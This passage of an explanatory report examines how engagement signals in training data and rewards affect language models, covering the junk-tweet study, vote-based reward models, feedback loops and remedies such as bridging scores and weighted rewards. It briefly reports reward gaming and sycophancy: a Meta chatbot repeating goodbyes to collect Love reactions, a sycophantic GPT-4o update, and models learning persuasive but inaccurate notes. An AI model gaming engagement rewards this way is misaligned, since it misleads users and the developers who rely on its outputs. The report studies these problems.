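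The researchers mixed junk and control tweets in five proportions, from no junk to all junk, using about 1.22 million tokens of each kind. They continued pre-training four small models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B) on these mixtures, then retrained each model on 5,000 instruction-following examples.

The table shows the results for Llama, the most sensitive of the four models, after training on only junk tweets or only control tweets. Higher scores are better for reasoning, long-context tasks and agreeableness, and worse for the rest. The reasoning test consists of school science questions, and the long-context tasks involve finding and combining information in about 4,000 tokens of text.

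| Test | Original model | Engagement: junk | Engagement: control | Content: junk | Content: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 76.6 |
| Long-context tasks | 93.9 | 71.0 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Risk on harmful instructions | 61.4 | 88.8 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 25.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
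| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 |

The paper's abstract gives 74.9 for reasoning after the engagement control, but its detailed tables give 72.1.

Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of engagement junk rose. But when the junk was sensational tweets, replacing a fifth of it with better tweets was enough to restore Llama's reasoning score. Engagement junk lowered the reasoning scores of the three Qwen models by about 4 to 7 points, compared with 15 for Llama.

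Much of the damage also occurred when the training text wasn't chosen for popularity. Llama's reasoning score fell to 66.6 after the same amount of training on ordinary web text and to 66.8 after training on random tweets. Each drop was about half the 20-point drop from engagement junk. On long-context tasks and harmful instructions, training on random tweets did more than three-quarters as much damage as training on junk. Popularity explains little of the harm from random tweets, since only about 3% of the tweets in the collection had more than 500 reactions, whereas half were short.

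### Was it popularity or brevity?

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on tweets chosen by only one of the two criteria. For popularity, they used tweets with more than 500 reactions as junk and tweets with none as the control. The table shows how many points higher or lower the model scored after training on junk than after training on the matching control.

| Test | Popularity alone | Brevity alone | Both |
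|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −16.6 | −10.0 | −14.9 |
| Long-context tasks | −13.7 | −16.9 | −18.7 |
| Risk on harmful instructions | +6.4 | +28.6 | +20.8 |

Popularity damaged reasoning more than brevity did, but brevity caused most of the damage to safety. After training on short tweets, Llama got 402 of 1,172 science questions wrong, about 120 of them without reasoning first. When the tweets were also popular, it got 501 wrong, about 375 of them without reasoning. Popular tweets seem to teach a model to skip reasoning for some reason other than their length, but the experiment doesn't show what that reason is.

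Anger is one possible reason. A classifier gave the short, popular tweets an average anger score of 0.016, compared with 0.003 for the long control tweets. Average toxicity was 0.052 for the popular tweets and 0.031 for the controls. These averages are low, and the two groups differ in both length and popularity. Xing and colleagues present them only as a possible explanation.

The tweets may also be too old to show much about the effects of payouts. The paper dates them to 2010, 13 years before X began sharing revenue. That date may be wrong, because Twitter then limited tweets to 140 characters, which is rarely more than 100 tokens.

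### Do the personality scores show hostility?

The rise in psychopathy scores is weak evidence that the model would write hostile posts. The scores come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model reads about situations and picks how it would respond. Xing and colleagues argue that this is more informative than asking a model to describe itself, but picking an option is quite different from writing a reply to a stranger.

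Some of the score changes are hard to interpret as hostility. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after it was trained on the long control tweets, which were not supposed to be harmful. Qwen3's fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after it was trained on the junk, and Qwen2.5 7B's stayed at about 1. Llama scored higher on both psychopathy and agreeableness after training on sensational junk than after training on the corresponding control text. Some of these changes may reflect how the models handle multiple-choice questions after retraining.

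The safety tests don't measure hostility either. They measure how far a model goes along with harmful requests, so a model that politely explained how to commit a crime would score badly.

### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained only on engagement junk. When it criticised its own reasoning, it made even more mistakes. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, it skipped reasoning about as often as it had originally, but GPT-4o mini was also supplying logic and facts.

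Retraining helped only partly. The researchers tried up to 50,000 instruction examples and, separately, up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text, which helped less. The best repaired models still did worse than the original, though the gap shrank from 20 points to 17 in reasoning, from 23 to 9 on long-context tasks and from 27 to 17 on harmful instructions.

This does not mean a few viral tweets would permanently damage a commercial model. When junk made up 20% of the tweets, Llama did as well on long-context tasks as it did with none. Its performance also fell much less when the researchers made each training step a tenth as large. Developers who train on trillions of tokens dilute tweets far more, although Xing and colleagues point out that a later update might rely heavily on recent posts.

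### Karma and upvotes

Developers have used popularity to choose training text since at least 2019, when OpenAI built the web corpus for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept a page only if the link had received at least three karma, a score based on upvotes and downvotes. This low threshold mostly removed pages that people ignored or disliked. The corpus was also built from the linked pages rather than the arguments about them on Reddit, so the filter probably did little to favour provocative pages.

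Researchers have also used votes to label one answer as better than another. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they built 1.1 million pairs of Reddit threads that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes "better". They trained reward models on the pairs, and the scores from a reward model can be used to train another model.

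Older comments have had longer to collect votes, so a higher score doesn't always mean that people liked a comment more. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,563 examples from Reddit, corrects for this. It counts a comment as preferred only if it has more votes than another and has not been visible for longer, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains. It covers 18 forums, from cooking to legal advice, where insults may win fewer votes than in political ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses the dataset.

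Votes also tend to favour longer answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter. More training and larger models reduced this bias. A developer who selects text by popularity may therefore get long explanations from Stack Exchange and short jokes and insults from Twitter.

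The quality of a reward model also depends on which site the votes come from. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, one of several benchmarks they used, the Reddit model scored 77.0 and the Stack Exchange model 84.4. The researchers, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, chose Stack Exchange and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests after adding the result to their training process. Safety scores mostly rose in their smaller model and were mixed in the larger one, so there is little sign that these votes taught the reward models to prefer harmful answers.

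Votes may not represent most readers, though. *Cura* (2023) used data from Reddit accounts that had made their votes public and found that the most active 10% cast 86% of the votes. These accounts may be unusual, but if voting is similarly concentrated across Reddit, a model trained on upvotes would mostly learn the tastes of the site's most active users.

### Social media posts in today's training data

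Some developers openly train on social media posts. SpacexAI, formerly called xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists posts, images, audio and video from X among the training data. The company excludes data from users who have opted out and filters for quality and safety. The summary does not mention choosing posts by popularity. Meta trains its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

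SpacexAI could probably select popular posts for training. X tells users that it may share public posts for training along with data about them, "such as engagement and reposts". An earlier version of xAI's *Privacy Policy* also listed views, likes and reposts among the data it collected. This doesn't show that popular posts got more weight in training, because a company could also use engagement data to remove spam or to find relevant posts when answering a question.

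### From paid posts to training data and back

Critics could reasonably worry about a loop in which payouts lead to provocative posts, models learn from those posts, and people use the models to make more of them. Some of these steps are well documented, but nobody seems to have studied the whole loop.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payment leads people to provoke more | Some evidence | A rise in toxicity on one Japanese site |
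| Provocative posts draw more engagement | Observed, but varies | Experiments and large correlational studies |
| Developers train on social media posts | Observed | Statements by SpacexAI and Meta |
| Developers give popular posts more weight | Observed for Reddit votes; conjecture for X | GPT-2's corpus and upvote datasets |
| Models that read these posts write more provocatively | Conjecture | No direct test |
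| People use AI to make provocative posts for money | Observed | Investigations of AI content farms |
| AI-made posts enter later training data | Observed for images; likely for posts | AI images in a large web dataset, cited by Ferbach and colleagues |

The loop could work even if developers ignore popularity. It may also depend less on the model than on its users, who can ask it for provocative posts.

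The loop could go further if more of the training text is AI-made. Suppose that the provocative share of human posts stays at 10%, and that popularity doubles the odds that an AI post collected by developers is provocative. If half the training text is AI-made, the provocative share of the model's output rises from 10% to 14% after one round and eventually levels off at 25%. If only a tenth is AI-made, it levels off at 11%. With no human text, it keeps rising towards 100%, as in the first worked example. Payouts could make human text less effective at limiting this rise by making human posts more provocative too.

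The direction of the change isn't certain either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that repeated training can work against users' preferences if other people maliciously choose which of the model's outputs it trains on. In experiments on political bias, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that repeated training could increase or reduce a model's initial bias, depending on the human text. More varied vocabulary in that text made the model's output drift further from it, while higher quality and more varied meaning reduced the drift. Repeated training on near-identical rage bait might therefore have quite different effects from repeated training on ordinary conversation.

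## Can engagement be used in training without rewarding provocation?

Engagement can probably be used in training without rewarding provocation if it is given little weight and something else penalises provocation, but nobody seems to have shown this for a model that writes social media posts. Researchers have tried several remedies on people or models, mostly to reduce falsehoods rather than provocation.

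### The case for engagement data

Engagement data is cheap and plentiful because people produce it just by using a product. It also comes from the product's intended users. Han and colleagues at Meta argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, so their judgements may differ from what everyday users want. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) makes a similar case for ordinary conversations, which are abundant, though researchers have lacked a good method for learning from them.

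Users also notice faults that models miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested two models on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had criticised an answer. Each model tried to improve the answer with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller one did so 53% of the time with it and 26% without.

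An AI judge was poor at recognising these improvements. When only the version written with the criticism had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A developer who relied on that judge would have discarded many real fixes. However, the AI model used as the judge was also used to label whether each problem was fixed, and its labels agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations. Written criticism is also much more informative than a click or a like.

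On social media, engagement helps predict what brings people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the public evidence and a workshop attended by people from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some people a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A platform that ignored engagement could lose users to its competitors.

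### Why pushing harder makes it worse

A proxy such as engagement can work well when training selects for it weakly and fail badly when training selects for it strongly. Suppose a model writes several drafts of a post, and training keeps the one with the highest predicted engagement. On average, one draft in 100 is provocative, and a provocative draft always wins. Training keeps a provocative draft 2% of the time when there are two to choose from and 4% of the time when there are four. With so few drafts, it mostly chooses between harmless ones and may well pick the best. With 100 drafts, it keeps a provocative one 63% of the time.

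Something similar seems to happen on real platforms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis, which found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to be called "bad for the world" by users.

### Asking people what they value

A platform can ask a random sample of users a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. It can then train a model to predict the answers and use the predictions alongside or instead of engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers when it ranked political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

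Platforms have therefore tested this on people, but to rank posts rather than to train a model that writes them. The effect on provocation is less clear. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences was less hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes a broader approach, re-ranking people's feeds to match the basic values they report. In its main experiment, people chose which of two feeds better reflected a value they held, which doesn't show whether the re-ranked feed was less provocative.

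The predictions are also weak. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. A writing model trained on such predictions could easily learn to produce text that scores well but that people do not value.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Several workshop participants had often found that users answered significantly differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. A company can therefore choose a question that supports what it already wanted to do. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

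A content farm cannot choose who receives a survey, so surveys are harder to rig than likes. But the farm could still make posts that sound worthwhile, for example by presenting an attack on immigrants as a public safety warning. A model trained on survey answers could learn to do the same.

### Changing the buttons

People can only react with the buttons a platform gives them, and a "like" may mean that a post is true, funny or on the reader's side. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig and colleagues added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. They ran six experiments with 951 people, using posts from a fact-checking website, half true and half false.

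In the first experiment, people used the new buttons more often than "like" and "dislike", and told true posts from false ones better with them. In the next two, new participants chose which posts to share and saw how others had reacted. The table shows the percentage of true posts they shared minus the percentage of false posts.

| Feedback | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or distrust | 18 points | 10 points |
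| Like or dislike | 9 points | 4 points |
| None | 8 points | 1 point |

People did not share less when they saw trust and distrust reactions. In the third experiment they shared 36% of posts, compared with 30% for those who saw likes and dislikes. The results held up when the researchers repeated the experiments. However, the reactions came from the first experiment, although participants believed they were live. Nobody could organise supporters to press "trust", and participants had no following to please or income to protect.

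Money may not be necessary as an incentive. *Does incentivization promote sharing “true” content online?* (Kapoor, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-day experiment with 908 people in India on a mock platform. Some gained 10 rupees for sharing a factual post and lost 4 for sharing a false one, while others gained 100 imaginary followers or lost 40. The two groups shared similar numbers of true posts and similar numbers of false ones.

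That result does not show that either reward worked. Kapoor and colleagues report that people shared more true posts once the rewards began, but participants saw five posts on the first day, without rewards, and 20 over the next two days, with them. No group went without rewards throughout, so the increase could simply reflect the larger number of posts. The rewards also favored careless sharing, because participants could expect to gain by sharing any post with at least a 29% chance of being true.

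Both studies are about truth, but a true post can still be rage bait. A content farm could pick out real crimes by immigrants and collect trust reactions for reporting them accurately, or it could add the reactions from its own accounts. No developer seems to have trained a model on trust reactions, but such a model might also learn to select true facts that provoke people.

A button for hiding unwanted posts may do more to reduce provocation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2022 Facebook analysis of light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. When Facebook used this feedback to predict what people would dislike and included the prediction in its ranking, "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common. More people also said posts were worth their time. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from measuring inflammatory content on a real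 platform.

Negative feedback is scarce, though. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Organised groups can also dismiss or report posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

A platform could instead reward posts that appeal to people with opposing views. X already does this for Community Notes. Raters score a note from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and X's program treats each rating as a sum:

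rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here *μ* is how generous raters are in general, and *iᵤ* is how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *fᵤ* and the note's slant is *fₙ*, so their product is high when the two match. The note's helpfulness once viewpoints are accounted for is *iₙ*. The program estimates all of these from the ratings. Its basic rule is to publish a note only if *iₙ* is above 0.4 and *fₙ* is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

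The same formula could score posts. Suppose 80 of 100 equally generous raters are on the right (*fᵤ* = 1), 20 are on the left (*fᵤ* = −1), and *μ* is 0.3. Everyone on the right loves post A and everyone on the left rejects it, while each side gives post B an average of 0.75.

| | Average on the right | Average on the left | Average overall | Helpfulness *iₙ* | Slant *fₙ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
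| Post A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

For post A, 0.3 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* must equal 1 and 0.3 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* must equal 0, which gives a helpfulness of 0.2. Post A wins on overall approval, but only post B passes X's test. Another thousand fans on the right would not help post A, because the formula puts their approval down to their viewpoint. (X's program also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, which this example ignores.)

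In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using this score to train models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a note, and the predicted *iₙ* would be the reward. *Supernotes* (2024) had already trained models on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings to predict which of several notes a varied jury would find most helpful.

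X has since trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that uses it. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to the public, while people still did all the rating. But only around one in ten of the posts it wrote notes for ended up showing one of them.

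These figures come from X's own team and don't isolate the effect of training, because the system also uses an ordinary version of Grok, filters out weak drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly. A model can also do well without such training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) gave a model instructions but no special training, and compared its notes with human ones using 108,169 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Raters' tags suggest that they found the model's language more neutral.

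Cross-group approval has therefore been tested live with both people and models, but mainly on short factual notes. Some evidence suggests that it also helps with other content. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful than those that engaged one side. Stray and colleagues report that their alternative rankings reduced polarization, although only one of the five was designed to favour posts that interest both parties.

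In simulations by Truong and colleagues, about 12% of raters could suppress every helpful note by consistently marking down notes they knew to be helpful. A content farm is more likely to want approval for its own posts, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that well-placed accounts can fake agreement between the two sides. The farm could build up some accounts that rate like the left and others that rate like the right, then have them all approve the same post.

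Li and colleagues warn that a model might also learn to score well by writing persuasive but inaccurate notes, or by settling on a bland style that offends nobody. Blandness might be acceptable if it reduces provocation, but the formula would also penalise accurate criticism that one side does not want to hear. Because the formula tracks only one dimension of disagreement, a post attacking a small group that both left and right dislike could score well.

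### Limiting the push

Developers can also keep engagement in the reward but make it compete with other goals:

reward = *wₑE* + *wₜT* + *wₛS* − *β* × drift

*E*, *T* and *S* are scores for engagement, truth and safety, and the *w*s are their weights. As in the earlier formulas, *β* sets the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Suppose a calm post scores 4 out of 10 for engagement, 9 for truth and 9 for safety, while a provocative one scores 9, 6 and 5. Before training, the model writes the provocative kind 10% of the time. The table shows each post's weighted score before the drift penalty, and the share of provocative posts after ideal training.

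| Weights (engagement, truth, safety) | Calm post | Provocative post | Provocative share, *β* = 1 | Provocative share, *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 35% | 14% |

If truth and safety split the remaining weight equally, the other post scores higher once engagement gets more than about 41% of the total weight. The drift penalty does not change which post scores higher, but it limits both the harm from bad weights and the benefit from good ones.

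Han and colleagues tested this kind of combined reward on real users of Meta's chatbot. They saw the model repeat its goodbyes turn after turn only when Love reactions had the higher weight. They suggest a future version could count Love reactions only when an answer is also very helpful. This minimum is stricter than a weighted sum, in which enough engagement can make up for any fault. If posts in the example needed a safety score of at least 6, the provocative one would lose whatever the weights.

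A developer could also use different weights for different subjects. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, which amounts to giving those signals a weight of zero. Cunningham and colleagues add that two other platforms at the workshop had special ranking rules for political and health content.

The main weakness is that truth and safety scores are proxies too. If a polite provocation also scored 9 for both, it would beat the calm post at any engagement weight above zero. Training would then favour polite provocation, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned from borderline cases that a model judge had missed. Developers who want less provocation may need to score it directly. None of this would restrain a content farm that trains an openly available model and sets its own weights for each score.

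### Filtering, or only measuring

A simpler approach is to remove popular but poor text before a model learns from it. Bie and colleagues did this by dropping notifications that many people had disliked. Platforms have tested similar filters on the content they show people, and the benefits can take time to appear. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

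These results suggest that provocative or trashy content may reduce a platform's engagement in the long run. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They could easily reject a filter that would have increased engagement later. Filters also miss some provocation. A content farm can keep rewording a post until it passes, and a model trained on the filtered text will still learn from any provocation that gets through.

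Developers could go further and use engagement only to check whether people find a model useful, not to train it. This greatly weakens the push towards provocation because far fewer choices then depend on engagement. Meta's training with Love reactions used roughly 1.3 million examples (about 10,000 steps of 128 each) and repeatedly favoured the best of four answers. A company that picks the more popular of two finished versions at each of ten releases makes only ten choices based on engagement.

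But ten choices can still matter if one version is much more provocative than the other. Han and colleagues suggest using their reward model to block any release that would reduce Love reactions, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Engagement would then influence which models are released, even if it was never used to train them. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o partly because it did well in user trials. Engagement is safer as a measurement if a model that fails a test for provocation is blocked regardless of its engagement results.

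Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on engagement with one that developers only chose for its engagement. Content farms already select AI-written posts by view count, so keeping engagement out of training doesn't stop them.
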